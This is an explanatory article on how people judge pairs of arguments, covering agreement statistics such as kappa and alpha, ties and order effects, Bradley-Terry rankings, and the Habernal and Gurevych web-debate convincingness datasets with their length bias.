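# How people judge pairs of AI-written arguments: their reasons, their agreement and what the judgments measure

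## Comparing two arguments and measuring agreement

In a pairwise judgment, someone reads two texts and picks the one that does better on a stated criterion. Researchers have long used these comparisons to measure things that have no natural unit, such as taste or image quality. They now use them on a large scale to judge the output of language models, the programs behind chatbots. When that output is an argument, the judges, called annotators, may be crowd workers paid a few cents per task or experts in the subject. Their choices support published claims that one model argues better than another, and developers also train models on these choices.

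The meaning of a choice between two arguments depends heavily on the question the judge was asked. Suppose a town is debating whether to cut its speed limit from 30 to 20 miles an hour, and a model has written two arguments in favour (both invented for this example).

> Argument A: "A car doing 20 stops in about half the distance of a car doing 30. Cut the limit and no child will be run over in this town again."

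> Argument B: "Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so a lower limit should reduce the number and severity of collisions, to the extent that drivers obey it."

An annotator asked which text is clearer will probably choose A. B should win on accuracy, because the second sentence of A is false. No speed limit rules out every accident. Annotators may disagree about which text is more persuasive, since some will respond to the child and others will distrust the promise. Persuasiveness can also mean either perceived persuasiveness, which is how persuasive a reader judges a text to be, or attitude change, which is how far the text shifts what its readers believe. A pairwise choice measures only perceived persuasiveness. Someone who already wants the lower limit can judge A more persuasive without changing their own view.

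Real annotators split in the same way. *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning* (Simpson and Gurevych, 2018) includes a pair of arguments from an online debate about who founded Singapore. One is a line in capitals saying Raffles was the boss, and the other describes his town plan. Two of three crowd workers found the argument about the town plan more convincing, and the third preferred the one in capitals.

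Some studies therefore ask a separate question about each criterion. In *Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality*, Gienapp, Stein and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers which of two texts had the better logical structure, which had the better style of speech, and which would be more useful in a debate. The correlations between the three sets of scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.63, where 1 would mean that the questions were interchangeable. An argument that scores well on style usually scores well on logic too, but there are many exceptions.

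### Why compare instead of score

An alternative to comparing two arguments is to show one at a time and ask for a score from 1 to 5, but people use such scales very differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, one annotator's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of scores at the ends of the scale ranged from 10% for one annotator to 81% for another.

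Comparing two items removes the disagreement caused by annotators' different thresholds. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) presents a model in which an annotator perceives some strength in each item. To label a single item, the annotator has to check that strength against a personal threshold, which varies from person to person. To compare two items, the annotator only needs to see which strength is greater. Annotators can still disagree about what the criterion means. If one takes "accurate" to mean free of false sentences and another takes it to mean right on the main point, they may still disagree about which speed limit argument is more accurate.

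Scores are also too coarse to capture some preferences. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, contains both scores and preferences for the same pairs of model answers. The two usually agreed, but when both answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of pairs.

Scoring has produced low agreement on arguments in particular. Gienapp and colleagues cite work by Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017), in which three experts scored arguments from 1 to 3 on fifteen aspects of quality and reached agreement of only 0.26 to 0.51, where 1 is perfect. Most of the direct evidence that comparisons produce higher agreement comes from studies of images. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, individual annotators' rankings correlated with the consensus at 0.78 to 0.92 when they made comparisons and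 at 0.71 to 0.87 when they gave scores, a real but modest gain. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) converted each person's scores into the choices they implied, to compare the two formats, and found consistently higher agreement for choices that people had made directly.

A comparison carries less information than two scores, because the scores imply a comparison but can't be recovered from one. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found that a single comparison is often much less noisy than a single score, and that comparing yields better estimates only when its noise is low enough to make up for the lost information. Comparisons also measure only relative quality, so a model's arguments could win 90% of their comparisons and still be bad. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a paper on computer-generated gestures, gives the example of a poor item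 that beats a very poor one by a wide margin.

### Ties, order and the number of pairs

For pairs that are close in quality, a study can either allow the answer "equally good" or force annotators to choose a side. Wang and colleagues forced a choice. Their annotators had six options, ranging from one response being much better to the other being much better, plus an option for pairs in which neither response was valid. This was meant to keep annotators from defaulting to a neutral answer and make them look harder at small differences. The drawback is that slight preferences and random guesses are recorded the same way. Over many annotators, random guesses should split about evenly and slight preferences should not, but an even split could also come from annotators divided into two firm camps.

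People often choose a tie when they have the option. *TODO* (2024) counted ties in 29.4% of the votes in a dataset from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models. The rate also varies by person, from zero to 25.7% in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. *Aya Model* (2024), on a multilingual language model, told its annotators to use ties sparingly and to separate "both good" from "both bad", which a single tie option would merge.

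The analyst then has to count the ties somehow. *Command A* (2025), on a commercial language model, treats each as half a win:

win rate = (wins + 0.5 × ties) / (wins + ties + losses)

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, drops ties. This choice matters most when ties are common. A model with 33 wins, 17 losses and 50 ties has a win rate of 58% if each tie counts as half a win and 66% if ties are dropped. Lee calls dropping them a best case for detecting a difference, since ties are concentrated in comparisons where the difference is small.

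In Wang and colleagues' data, annotators preferred the response shown second in 41.6% of tasks and the one shown first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or people may have favored the text they read last. Annotators also scored each response separately, and those scores show a gap of similar size. This fits the first explanation, but people scored the responses in sequence too, so order could also have affected the scores.

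Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, provided a cleaner test in August 2009, when it stopped listing equally scored answers from oldest to newest and began to shuffle them. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) found that users had been up to 30% more likely to choose an older answer when it was listed first than after positions were randomised. Here the first position had the advantage, so no fixed correction would suit both cases. The usual remedy is to randomise the order for every annotator. Position still affects individual choices, but it helps each text equally often, so it adds noise instead of bias. Because of this noise, two annotators who see a close pair in opposite orders may disagree only because of the order.

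Comparing each of n arguments with every other takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, because each argument pairs with n − 1 others and n(n − 1) counts every pair twice. Ten arguments make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Having a second person judge every pair doubles the number of judgments.

Gienapp and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons by sampling pairs. They divide the arguments into equal groups, arrange the groups in a ring, and compare each argument with all the others in its own group and the two neighbouring groups. With 24 arguments in six groups of four, each argument is compared with three others in its own group and eight in the neighbouring groups, which makes 132 pairs instead of the 276 needed to compare every pair. Every argument appears in the same number of pairs, and any two arguments are linked either directly or through comparisons with other arguments.

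To test how closely a ranking from a sample of judgments matches the ranking from all of them, they used twenty topics of 32 web debate arguments each. Five crowd workers had already judged every pair, giving 2,480 judgments per topic. A ranking built from only 368 of these, with one vote per pair, correlated at 0.92 with the full ranking, and one built from 176 correlated at 0.82. Using about 368 judgments on fewer pairs, with two votes each, gave 0.91. A second vote on the same pair therefore improved the ranking no more than a first vote on a new pair.

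They then built a corpus of 1,271 arguments on 20 topics. For each of their three questions, they collected one vote on about 34% of the possible pairs, at a total cost of $805.54. The 93% saving they report is compared with collecting five votes on every pair. Compared with one vote on every pair, the saving would be about 66%. They estimate that plain scoring would have cost even less, at around $150 per question instead of $269. Because only one person judged each pair, nobody can work out how often two people would have agreed.

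### Agreement beyond chance

Measuring agreement requires two or more annotators to judge at least some of the same pairs. Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two annotators make the same choice. Here are invented results for two people who judged the same 50 pairs.

| | Annotator 2 chose text 1 | Annotator 2 chose text 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 chose text 1 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
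| Annotator 1 chose text 2 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 50 |

They agreed on 20 + 15 = 35 pairs, so raw agreement is 35/50, or 70%. That sounds respectable until one considers that two people tossing coins would have agreed on about half. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, set out the standard correction, which asks how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the annotators actually reached:

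kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A chance-corrected agreement statistic is 0 when judges agree as often as expected by chance, 1 when they agree perfectly, and negative when they agree less often than expected by chance. The common statistics differ mainly in how they estimate chance agreement.

Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, estimates chance agreement from how often each annotator chose each text. Annotator 1 chose text 1 half the time and annotator 2 chose it 60% of the time. If they had chosen independently at those rates, both would have chosen text 1 in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of cases and text 2 in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. Chance agreement is therefore 50%. Observed agreement is 70%, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

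Fleiss' kappa works for any fixed number of annotators and pools their choices to estimate chance agreement. Of the 100 choices in the table, 55 went to text 1, so chance agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% and kappa is 0.39. With three or more annotators, agreement on a single pair of arguments is the share of pairs of annotators who made the same choice. The three crowd workers who split two to one over Singapore form three such pairs, of which one agrees, so their agreement is one third, the lowest possible with three people and two options.

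Krippendorff's alpha puts the same idea in terms of disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement in the table is 15/50, or 0.30. Expected disagreement is the chance that two choices drawn at random from the pool of 100 differ, which is 2 × 55 × 45/(100 × 99) = 0.50. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.30/0.50 = 0.40. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) explains that the statistic works with any number of annotators and with missing judgments. It can also count a small difference on a graded scale as less disagreement than a complete reversal. For plain choices between two texts, the three coefficients rarely differ by much.

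When judges choose the two options equally often, chance agreement is 50% and the formula simplifies to kappa = 2 × raw agreement − 1. Raw agreement of 56% then gives a kappa of 0.12, 71% gives 0.42 and 81% gives 0.62. (Published kappas can differ from these by about 0.01 because of rounding. For example, raw agreement of 70.6% rounds to 71% but gives a kappa of 0.41.) The seemingly modest difference of 25 percentage points between 56% and 81% is therefore the difference between near-random and fairly solid agreement.

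When one option is much more popular than the other, the same raw agreement gives a lower alpha. In Krippendorff's example, two observers sort ten items into two categories and agree on six, but 14 of their 20 choices fall in one category. Alpha is 0.095; it would have been 0.24 if the choices had been evenly split. Artstein and Poesio give a more extreme case: if 95% of items belong to one category, two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree 90.5% of the time, so raw agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

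When annotators compare two models, kappa depends on whether the analyst records their choices by side or by model. Suppose annotators prefer model X to model Y in 90% of pairs and agree with each other 85% of the time. If the choices are recorded as "left" or "right", with the sides randomised, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.70. If the same choices are recorded as "X" or "Y", chance agreement is 82% and kappa is 0.17. Both figures are correct, so a kappa is hard to interpret without a description of the categories. The higher figure includes the annotators' shared preference for X, while the lower one reflects how well they agree on which pairs are the exceptions.

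There is no settled standard for how much agreement is enough, and Artstein and Poesio call the choice of a threshold "little more than a black art". One widely used scale, from medical research, labels agreement scores of 0.4 to 0.6 "moderate" and 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial". Content analysts who follow Krippendorff treat 0.8 as a minimum for serious purposes.

An agreement figure also depends on whether the researchers calculated it before or after filtering the judgments. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.489 for their annotators' raw preferences, weighted so that large disagreements count more. They then kept only the three most similar judgments for each pair and dropped the pairs on which even those three were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Removing pairs whose average judgment was zero raised it to 0.878. Choosing the most similar judgments is bound to raise agreement,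 so 0.489 is the figure that describes how people judged the pairs. The filtering does make sense for training a model on clear cases, and the paper reports every step.

### How a majority can be stable when agreement is low

Agreement can be low even when most people prefer the same argument. Suppose 65% of people would choose argument A over argument B if they had to pick one. Two annotators drawn at random both pick A with probability 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.4225 and both pick B with probability 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.1225, so they agree 54.5% of the time. If every pair in a study had a 65–35 split, with A the favourite in half the pairs and B in the other half, kappa would be 0.09, which most readers would take as a sign that the annotation had failed.

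Now let three annotators vote. A wins if all three choose it or if exactly two do:

0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 = 0.275 + 0.444 ≈ 0.72

So the majority label, the choice that most annotators of a pair make, is A 72% of the time. With eleven annotators it is A 85% of the time, and with a hundred and one it almost always is. Individual annotators agree no more often than before, but a larger panel is more likely to reflect the population's overall preference for A.

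Two separate groups of three people would reach the same majority on this pair only about 60% of the time, and 28% of such groups would label B the winner. Studies often treat majority labels from three annotators as correct answers, which is risky on pairs like this one. By Lee's rule of thumb, the number of judgments needed to detect a preference reliably is about 2.63 divided by the square of the preference's distance from 50%. The rule is meant for comparisons between models, but the arithmetic is the same for one pair of texts. A 65% preference needs about 117 judgments, and a 56% preference about 731.

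A majority label also leaves out the minority's judgments. Narimanzadeh and colleagues object to this for votes on single items, because the discarded votes come from people who see the matter differently and are not random mistakes. In the example above, the label "A" leaves no record of the 35% of readers whom B would have served better.

The 65% figure could also mean either that about two thirds of readers firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, or that everyone wavers and would answer differently tomorrow. Asking the same people twice can distinguish these cases. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators rate pairs of model responses on five-point scales for form, for meaning and overall, then rate some pairs again. Their repeat ratings differed from the first by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average and never by more than one point, so they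 either held steady views or remembered their earlier answers. They disagreed with one another mostly about meaning, where the correlation between annotators was 0.45, compared with 0.69 for form.

### From many choices to one strength per argument

A pile of pairwise choices is not yet a ranking. The usual way to produce one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each argument i a positive strength p_i and assumes that

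P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

Suppose arguments A, B and C have strengths 4, 2 and 1. Then A beats B with probability 4/6, or 67%, B beats C with probability 2/3, also 67%, and A beats C with probability 4/5, or 80%. Only the ratios matter, so strengths of 40, 20 and 10 would give the same probabilities. In practice, the analyst starts with the observed choices and looks for the strengths that make them most likely. If the model holds, the results of A against B and B against C also give information about A against C, which is why judging only a sample of the pairs can work.

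Undefeated arguments and ties often cause technical problems. An argument that has won every comparison has no finite best-fitting strength, because a higher value always fits slightly better. Gienapp and colleagues therefore add an imaginary opponent that has won once and lost once against every argument. To handle ties, they use an extension of the model with a parameter θ, which multiplies the opponent's strength in the formula. With θ = 1.5, two equally strong arguments each win 40% of the time and tie in the remaining 20%. How much ties matter in practice seems to vary. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) found that Bradley-Terry rankings did poorly when a large fraction of comparisons ended in ties. In a simulation on generated text, however, the pairwise ranking still correlated at 0.8 with the reference ranking when half of the outcomes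 were ties.

Cycles are a deeper problem. Suppose readers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each time by 20 votes to 10. Every argument has then won 30 of its 60 votes, so the model assigns all three the same strength and predicts 50% for each pair, although readers split two to one on each. It would produce the same output for three evenly matched arguments. Simpson and Gurevych tried two other scoring methods on small artificial sets of preferences, and both gave equal scores to the arguments in a cycle. One of them, the web-page ranking algorithm PageRank, also placed an argument outside the cycle below all three, even though that argument had won its only comparison.

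Majority votes can form a cycle even when each annotator is consistent. Suppose one annotator judges by clarity and ranks three arguments A, B, C, a second judges by accuracy and ranks them B, C, A, and a third judges by vividness and ranks them C, A, B. By two votes to one, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A vague question such as "which is better?" can lead to this because it leaves each annotator to choose the criterion. Researchers have tested how often such cycles occur with real arguments from web debates.

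### Reliability and validity

Everything so far concerns reliability, which is whether different annotators, or the same one twice, give the same judgment. Validity is whether the judgment measures what it is meant to measure. Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a precondition for showing validity, because if annotators contradict one another, some of them must be wrong or the instructions must be unsuitable. They add that agreement does not guarantee validity, because two people can share a prejudice and both be mistaken.

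Annotators can all agree on which argument is more accurate and still be wrong. If argument A were the less accurate case for the lower speed limit but every annotator called it the more accurate one, perhaps because it reads so smoothly, agreement would be perfect. Only a check against the facts would reveal the error.

Annotators who honestly report their own reactions can disagree about which argument is more persuasive without any of them being wrong, because argument A may sway one kind of reader and argument B another. Narimanzadeh and colleagues accept such disagreement for subjective qualities in general and aim to measure the average perception in the population. On that view, a 65–35 split can be a valid finding about perceived persuasiveness. But it is weak evidence that A is more persuasive to any particular reader, and it doesn't show whether either text changes anyone's mind.

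Shared shortcuts are a harder problem because they raise agreement while lowering validity. Gienapp and colleagues found that their quality scores correlated with text length at 0.63 to 0.65, and they considered whether crowd workers had voted for the longer text without reading all of it. Among texts of more than 100 words, the correlation fell to between 0.28 and 0.37. They concluded that much of the effect came from very short texts that deserved their low scores, because justifying a claim takes some space. This explanation is reasonable, but a weaker tendency to favor longer texts would produce much the same pattern.

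## Why people preferred one web debate argument to another

Researchers can try to find out what annotators favour, such as longer texts, by asking them to explain their choices. In *Which argument is more convincing?* (2016), Habernal and Gurevych did this on a large scale with arguments posted on debate websites. Annotators saw two arguments for the same side, chose between them and briefly explained why. Researchers later used much the same format for text written by language models.

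Habernal and Gurevych took 16 debates, ranging from whether to ban plastic water bottles to whether Firefox is better than Internet Explorer. They treated each side of a debate as a separate topic, which gave 32 topics. From each topic they drew 25 to 35 arguments of 10 to 110 words and paired every argument with every other in that topic, making 16,927 pairs in all. (The pair about the founder of Singapore comes from this collection.) The two arguments in a pair always supported the same side, because people find it hard to set aside their own beliefs on a subject like abortion and might otherwise pick the side they agreed with.

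Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged each pair. They could choose either argument or call the two equally convincing, and they had to write a reason of 30 to 140 characters. About 3,900 people took part, at a total cost of $5,520. Workers could also state their own view of the topic. Of these workers, 66% reported none, 20% shared the view that the arguments supported and 14% opposed it. Habernal and Gurevych concluded from this that there should be no systematic bias. But 66% is surprisingly high for debates that include evolution and gay marriage, and some of these workers may just have been following the instruction not to express a position.

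One topic was whether physical education should be mandatory in schools. An argument in favour began "physical education should be mandatory cuhz 112,000 people have died" and attributed the deaths, all in 2011, to a lack of exercise. In one pair, the other argument was that some children, especially rich ones, understand nothing except physical education. Four of the five workers chose the argument about deaths and the fifth called it a tie. One of the four liked its use of statistics, two mentioned health, and one found the other argument harsh.

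The argument about deaths lost another comparison, to a longer text about fitness and teamwork. One worker said they gave up at the word "cuhz", another complained about spelling and grammar, and a third pointed out that it had only one fact. Nobody had mentioned its spelling in the first comparison, where the other text was no better written. The reasons describe differences between two texts, so the same argument can draw different comments when it is compared with a different text.

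### What the choices leave out about accuracy

The instructions told workers to be objective and not to judge the truth of "the proposition". That could mean only the claim under debate, here that physical education should be mandatory, which would leave workers free to mark an argument down for a false statistic. It could also mean any statement in an argument, which would rule that out. Either way, nobody asked workers to check the figure of 112,000 deaths, and one counted it in the argument's favour simply because it was a statistic.

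The instruction makes sense in a study of convincingness, because without it many workers would probably have voted for whatever they already believed. But it means that winning a comparison in this dataset is no evidence that an argument is accurate. A worker could follow the instruction and still prefer the speed limit argument with the claim that no child will ever be run over again. The dataset also can't show how often people would have noticed a falsehood if asked to look for one.

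### Seventeen kinds of reason

In a follow-up paper, *What makes a convincing argument?* (2016), Habernal and Gurevych sorted the written reasons into classes. Software first split each reason into units that made a single point and identified which argument each unit was about. For example, the comment that one argument went into detail while the other had only one fact became two units. After several pilot rounds, the researchers settled on 19 labels, two of which marked units to discard. Crowd workers couldn't keep 19 labels in mind, so the researchers arranged them in a decision tree of simple questions that narrowed the choice. In total, 776 workers labelled 26,000 units, with five workers per unit. The workers saw only the unit, not the arguments.

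The researchers then removed three groups of units:

- 3,859 that explained nothing or were too specific to the topic;
- 2,455 that praised the losing argument or criticised the winning one;
- 3,790 that contradicted a reason given for the same argument in another pair, such as "off topic" in one and "on topic" in the other.

In many of the 2,455, the software may have mistaken which argument a unit referred to. But a worker can sensibly choose one argument for its facts while admitting that the other is better written, and this step deletes the admission. The final labels therefore describe only what counted for the winner and against the loser, not the trade-offs. They cover 9,111 pairs, about half of which have only one label.

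The published counts for individual labels come from *Argumentation Quality Assessment* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017), which used 736 of these pairs. A pair can appear in several rows.

| About | Stated reason | Pairs (of 736) |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | More details, facts or examples; better or deeper reasoning | 536 |
| Winner | Clear, crisp or well written | 86 |
| Winner | Objective, or considers other views | 79 |
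| Winner | More credible or confident | 68 |
| Winner | Well thought through or smart | 39 |
| Winner | Sticks to the topic | 34 |
| Winner | Makes the reader think | 26 |
| Loser | No credible evidence or no facts | 115 |
| Loser | Only an opinion or a rant | 64 |
| Loser | Language errors, humour or sarcasm | 55 |
| Loser | Generally weak or vague | 50 |
| Loser | Nonsense or confusing | 37 |
| Loser | Attacking or abusive | 34 |
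| Loser | Unclear or hard to follow | 18 |
| Loser | Irrelevant reasons | 16 |
| Loser | Too little reasoning | 11 |
| Loser | Off topic | 10 |

The most common label applies to 73% of the pairs, and the full dataset is heavily skewed towards it too. It is also the vaguest label, because it would cover both a worker who wrote that an argument had five examples and one who wrote that its reasoning was better. We therefore can't tell from the 73% whether people were rewarding the amount of material or its quality. Clear writing counted in the winner's favour in 12% of pairs. Language problems counted against the loser in 7%, and being hard to follow in only 2%. There is no label for an argument being false, and the closest ones are about credibility and evidence.

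These percentages are a record of what people chose to mention. With a limit of 140 characters, workers probably wrote down whatever struck them most, and a factor that they left out may still have mattered. (Whether stated reasons are the real causes of a choice is a further question, which later experiments address.)

Many of the losing arguments were very poor. The full dataset has 3,710 pairs in which the loser has exactly one label. In 45% of these, people objected that the loser was off topic, nonsense or not an argument at all. In another 32% they objected to its reasoning and evidence, and in 23% to its language and presentation. Text from current language models is usually fluent and on topic, so people comparing two generated arguments would have fewer such easy reasons to prefer one. The labels are a useful list of what people notice, but their frequencies are unlikely to be the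 same for generated arguments.

The pair of physical education arguments about teamwork received four labels: the winner had more detail and made the reader think, and the loser had language errors and not enough support. Three of these clearly match what the workers wrote. "Makes the reader think" is less well supported, since the closest comments were that the winner made "good points" and "compelling points".

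Habernal and Gurevych checked the labels that workers had assigned without seeing the arguments. They showed workers the original pair with two sets of labels, the true set and a false one in which a few labels had been replaced at random. For the physical education pair, in a false set, the losing argument might be labelled abusive and off topic instead of badly written and poorly supported. Workers recognised the true set 82% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

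The labels therefore describe the pairs much better than partly random ones do. This is a fairly easy test, because random labels are often obviously wrong. One might, for example, call an argument about deaths from lack of exercise off topic in a debate about physical education. The researchers also sampled 500 pairs and had nine workers judge each, but it is unclear why the 82% covers only 235 pairs.

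### Estimated competence in place of kappa

Habernal and Gurevych did not report kappa or alpha for the original choices because other researchers had disputed whether these measures suit crowdsourcing. There is a reasonable case for leaving them out, since an agreement coefficient is a single average over thousands of people, some careful and some not, while users of the dataset need to know how far to trust the label on each pair.

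The researchers used a program called MACE, which estimates the most likely label for each pair and the competence of each worker at the same time. It rates workers who tend to vote with the others as more competent and gives their votes more weight. The researchers discarded the 5% of pairs with the least certain labels, which left 16,081. They also read the written reasons and rejected 1,161 judgments from workers who had pasted the same text repeatedly, argued for their own opinion or written nonsense.

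This kind of weighting is good at catching people who click at random, but it measures competence by agreement with other workers. A careful reader with unusual taste, such as a preference for short arguments, can look the same as someone who isn't paying attention.

The researchers estimated human performance from the pilot study by comparing the vote of the highest-ranked worker on each pair with the estimated correct label. The two matched 93.5% of the time. This figure doesn't measure how often people agree, because it includes only the highest-ranked worker's vote on each pair, and that vote had helped to decide the label.

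The size of the dataset gives a lower estimate of agreement. The 16,081 pairs come with 56,446 reasons from workers who had voted for the final label. With five votes per pair, this means about 3.5 votes out of five, or 70%, matched the label, so a typical pair had one or two dissenters. Even 70% overstates the agreement, because each vote helped decide the label it is compared with.

### Whether convincingness is a strict order

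Convincingness is transitive if, whenever argument A is more convincing than B and B is more convincing than C, A is also more convincing than C. A strict total order is transitive and has no ties, so every argument has its own place in the ranking. Bradley-Terry scores and other rankings assume something close to a strict total order, and Habernal and Gurevych tested that assumption.

For each topic, they built a graph with arrows from the winner of a pair to the loser. They added the pairs one at a time and left out any that would have completed a cycle, because a cycle breaks transitivity.

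The order of adding matters, because the pair that gets left out is always the one that arrives last. The researchers therefore gave every pair a weight:

weight = σ(G − 10 × O), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

G is the total competence of the workers who voted for the final label, and O is the total competence of everyone else. If all five workers have a competence of 0.8 and vote the same way, the weight is σ(4) = 0.98. If one dissents, the weight drops to σ(3.2 − 8) = 0.008. Starting with the highest weights therefore means starting with the unanimous pairs.

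An average topic had 529 pairs. Removing 26 with uncertain labels and 103 ties left 400. The results depended on which pairs went in first:

| Pairs added first | Pairs added before the first cycle | Pairs left out in the end (of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Most certain | 199 | 35 |
| Random order | 84 | 42 |
| Least certain | 37 | 60 |

Habernal and Gurevych concluded that convincingness has the properties of a strict total order when ties are not allowed. They used the most-certain-first method to produce a cleaned dataset of 11,650 pairs, which most later work uses.

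People's judgments of convincingness in these debates were close to a consistent order, which is enough to make a ranking useful. To eliminate cycles, the researchers had to remove only 1,142 of the 12,792 pairs that were not ties, or 9%. They would have had to remove far more if the votes had followed no order. The lack of cycles in the cleaned dataset is not itself evidence of an order, because the researchers removed them.

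Habernal and Gurevych also report that many pairs of arguments were linked both by a direct arrow and by a long chain of other arguments. They treat this as further evidence of transitivity, but they measured it after removing the cycles, which guaranteed that the chains and arrows would agree. If a chain leads from A to Z and there are no cycles, a direct arrow between the two can only point from A to Z.

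Calling the order strict is an overstatement, mainly because of the ties, which made up 20% of the 16,081 labels. The researchers set them aside before running the test. When they kept the ties and merged tied arguments into a single point on the graph, they had to leave out at least 132 of about 503 pairs (26%), and the average graph shrank from 33 points to 16. Ties cause this problem because small differences add up. Argument A may be too close to B to call, and B too close to C, while A is clearly better than C.

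The missing 9% is also hard to interpret. Cycles appeared much sooner when disputed pairs were added first. Careless votes would explain this, but so would workers judging by different criteria, since that only produces cycles where people are divided. Five votes per pair are too few to tell these explanations apart. If workers did use different criteria, the cleaning removed real disagreement about what makes an argument convincing. Habernal and Gurevych call the strict order a "working hypothesis", and they also released the uncleaned data.

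Researchers can also deal with contradictions without deleting pairs. Simpson and Gurevych trained several programs to predict winners, using one raw vote per pair with all the conflicts and ties left in, and tested them on the cleaned labels. A standard classifier was 79% accurate when trained on clean data and 70% when trained on the raw votes. The accuracy of their own method, which treats each vote as a noisy sign of an underlying strength, fell only from 79% to 77%.

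### Comparing the crowd with expert scores

Wachsmuth and colleagues, including Habernal and Gurevych, compared the crowd's choices with the three experts' scores mentioned earlier. The experts scored 304 of the web debate arguments on fifteen dimensions taken from theories of argumentation. The four main dimensions are overall quality, cogency (whether the premises are believable, relevant and sufficient), effectiveness (whether the argument persuades its audience) and reasonableness (whether it is acceptable to the audience and deals with counterarguments). Eleven narrower dimensions, such as clarity and credibility, fall under the last three.

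For each of the 736 pairs, the researchers checked whether the crowd's winner also had the higher expert score. They summarised the results with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the winner always scores higher and −1 if it always scores lower. Expert scores for overall quality had the highest correlation with the crowd's choices, at 0.64. Without tied scores, that would mean the experts agreed with the crowd in 82% of pairs. The correlation was only 0.44 for clarity and 0.38 for emotional appeal.

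This is decent evidence that the crowd's preferences track a broader notion of quality, but weaker evidence that they track accuracy. The dimension closest to accuracy is whether the premises are worthy of belief, which had a correlation of 0.58, but a false premise can seem believable to an expert reader.

The researchers also calculated the correlations separately for each stated reason, and most reasons matched the related expert scores. When workers called the losing argument unclear, the correlation with the experts' clarity scores was 0.91. When they called it abusive, the correlation with acceptability to the audience was 1.00. Wachsmuth and colleagues warn that these figures are inflated, especially for rare labels, because each uses only the pairs in which somebody gave that reason. The label "unclear" covers just 18 pairs. Surprisingly, complaints about a lack of credible evidence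 had a correlation of only 0.52 with the experts' credibility scores.

The reasons also don't separate one quality from another. In the pairs where workers called the loser unclear, their choices had a correlation of 0.86 with the experts' ratings of how believable the premises were, almost as high as with the ratings of clarity. Perhaps people who write unclearly also tend to argue badly, or the experts may have found it hard to give a confusing text credit for anything.

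An argument could win a comparison without experts rating it highly. Arguments that workers praised for having more detail or better reasoning had an average expert score of 1.57 out of 3 for overall quality, almost the same as the 1.55 average for arguments they criticised for having no credible evidence.

Wachsmuth and colleagues then had ten crowd workers score each of the 304 arguments on the same dimensions. They split each argument's scores into two sets of five and compared each set's averages with the experts'. For overall quality, alpha was 0.43 for one set and only 0.28 for the other. They concluded that five scores per argument were not enough. Comparisons may need fewer judgments than scores do, but this result is a reason to be cautious about labels based on five votes.

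### How far length predicts the winner

If people prefer arguments with more details and facts, picking the longer argument should work fairly well. *Length, Interchangeability, and External Knowledge* (Potash, Bhattacharya and Rumshisky, 2017) reports that this rule picked the winner in 77.3% of the cleaned pairs. Habernal and Gurevych had trained two programs on the same task. A classifier with tens of thousands of linguistic features, including spelling, grammar and sentiment, reached 78.1%, and a neural network reached 75.7%.

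The classifier and the length rule also succeeded on the same topics, with a correlation of 0.96 between their accuracies across the 32 topics. Potash and colleagues concluded that most of the classifier's predictive power came from length. But length was not the only useful predictor. Their own best program, which combined information about the words in each argument and ignored their order, reached 82.5% accuracy.

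Picking the longer argument predicts 77% of choices, but length may not be the cause of any of them. Longer arguments usually contain more information, and the arguments here ranged from 10 to 110 words. In *Are You Convinced?*, an IBM study, Gleize, Shnarch and colleagues (2019) compared the length rule with their own neural network on pairs that had a single stated reason. The network did better where workers had mentioned language, careful thought or an off-topic argument. The length rule did better where they had mentioned more detail or too little support, and where they had praised an argument as balanced, though that last reason applied to only 3% of the pairs.

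So length best predicts which argument workers chose where they said they cared about information. The web debate data fit two explanations. Workers may have chosen the more informative argument, which happened to be longer, or they may have been impressed by the longer text and then explained their choice by saying it had more detail.

### Pairs of similar length

Later datasets removed most of the differences in length. Gleize and colleagues collected 5,697 pairs of evidence sentences from Wikipedia, in which one sentence was at most 30% longer than the other. Wikipedia's editing also evened out the grammar and style. Choosing the longer sentence matched people's preference in only 53% of these pairs, but Gleize and colleagues' network matched it in 73%, so the preferences had some pattern that length could not explain.

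For *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), another IBM group, Toledo, Gretz and colleagues, collected new arguments from debate club members and the public. Each argument had to be 8 to 36 words long. The researchers paired arguments for the same side whose lengths differed by no more than 20%. The length rule was right in 55% of these pairs, compared with 76% of the web debate pairs. A language model they trained on the task reached 80%.

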